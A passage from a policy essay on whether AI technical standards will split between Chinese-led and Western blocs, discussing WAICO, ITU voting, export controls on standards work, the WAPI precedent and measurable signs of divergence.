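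Whether WAICO will divide AI standards depends on what it does. Caixin Global sees it as part of China's ambition to lead global AI standards and infrastructure. Klerk.ru lists more modest activities: exchanging experience and technology, coordinating national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and helping members use AI in industry and medicine. None of these requires the drafting committees and ballots that a standards body needs. At the summit, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and complained about "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for sanctions (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*).

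WAICO could still influence standards without writing any. Its members could agree on a position before an ITU meeting, as EU members did in June, when their ministers approved common positions for the Doha conference (Council of the EU's *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026)). If all 194 ITU members voted on a text, 38 coordinated votes would leave China needing 60 more for a majority. China could also supply equipment and training through WAICO, which would give members a stake in Chinese specifications.

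No G7 or EU country signed in July, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, so the membership looks like a bloc in that respect. But it also looks fairly loose, because Brazil was a first sponsor of the American resolution on AI in 2024, and WAICO members don't have to give up ISO, IEC or ITU standards. Shared political values can't explain a group that contains both Brazil and Belarus. An interest in cheaper technology explains it better, though Russia and Cuba also have security reasons to support an alternative to American leadership.

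China has invited its rivals to join Waico. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reports that China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called on the United States to join before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The Azerbaijani site Zerkalo.az, citing the Brussels outlet Rapporteur, reports a similar offer to the European Commission, which had already signed up to Pax Silica on behalf of the whole EU. China gives up nothing by making these offers, and they let it present the organisation as open, so they are weak evidence that it expects Western members. The American–Chinese dialogue on AI announced on 26 September is a better sign that the two governments still want a channel for direct talks.

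### When export controls reach the committee room

Export controls can disrupt standards work even if nobody intends them to. American rules cover know-how as well as goods, so an engineer who explains an unpublished technique to a foreign colleague may be exporting it. Published standards are exempt, but drafting a standard involves discussing unpublished ideas.

In May 2019, the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which meant firms needed a licence to supply it. American companies were unsure what their engineers could legally say in meetings that Huawei attended, and some held back. The Commerce Department decided that this was reducing US influence. In 2020 it allowed firms to share certain technology with Huawei for standards development, and it widened the exemption in 2022 and 2024.

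The episode supports both positions. Controls on one company's supplies began to affect standards work almost immediately, as those who expect a split would predict. But the US government then exempted the committees' work from its controls, because American firms would otherwise have left the drafting to others. A later administration could withdraw the exemption. The November 2026 rule on remote access and the disputed MATCH Act target chips, computing power and machines rather than committee meetings, but wider controls on know-how would bring back the same uncertainty.

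Export controls could also affect standards, though less strongly, through third countries. American firms now need a licence to ship advanced chips to countries including Indonesia and Brazil, both founding members of WAICO. This is no sign that they are being punished for joining, since three members of Pax Silica face restrictions too. The effect could come later, if governments that find American chips hard to obtain buy Chinese systems instead.

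### What a split would look like

AI standards could divide in a limited way, with one common layer and added national requirements, as wireless security standards did. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use its own security standard, WAPI, instead of the one built into Wi-Fi. It suspended the requirement the next year after American objections, and in 2006 ISO and IEC members rejected WAPI as an international standard. China later expected phones sold there to support both. Wi-Fi remained a world standard, while manufacturers paid for an extra feature in China.

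Opposed blocs should find it easiest to agree on terminology and test methods. A shared method for measuring a model's error rate gives neither side power over the other, and either can check the result. They should also be able to agree on standards for managing AI within an organisation, as long as these let each user set its own limits. Agreement is less certain on formats that let products work together. These formats offer the largest gains from a common standard, but they also bring licence fees and dependence that make governments wary, so a jointly written format has better prospects than one taken from a single country's firms.

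Security standards are the most likely to divide the blocs. These might cover how a system encrypts its communications, how a chip reports its location, or how one AI agent proves its identity to another. A hidden weakness in such a standard could help a rival's intelligence service. Fear of such a weakness led to the rejection of Simon and Speck. A government may also refuse a standard on facial recognition or censorship, even if it trusts the text, because the standard would restrict what the state does at home. Better inspection of a draft could reduce concerns about hidden weaknesses but would not resolve this objection.

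A fall in the share of a country's AI standards that are identical to international ones would be the clearest numerical sign of a split. If China had 40 AI standards on subjects that ISO and IEC also cover, and 30 were identical to the international text, the share would be 75 percent. If two years later it had 50 and still only 30 were identical, the share would have fallen to 60 percent. Researchers should leave out subjects with no international standard, since a country that moves first on a new subject isn't rejecting one. They should also calculate the share for the United States and the EU, because the European case shows that a fall may come from regulation rather than rivalry.

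Behaviour in SC 42 would give an earlier warning. At Versailles in 2024, the United States and Britain objected to Indian projects as well as a Chinese one, which does not fit a split into two opposed blocs. The view that technical work is insulated from politics would be in doubt if objections began to follow alliances whatever the subject, or if the United States or China stopped sending experts, nominating editors or adopting finished texts. It would also be in doubt if a law required a domestic standard where a suitable international one existed and gave no technical reason for the difference.

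A rival declaration, or a new organisation with few Western members, would be weaker evidence of a split than it seems, because it does not show which specifications firms build to. WAICO would become evidence of a split if it issued technical standards that conflicted with those of ISO, IEC or the ITU and its members made the WAICO standards compulsory. If buyers in countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kazakhstan then insisted on equipment that met both sets of standards, manufacturers would have a commercial reason to keep the two compatible, even if the governments that wrote them did not want to.
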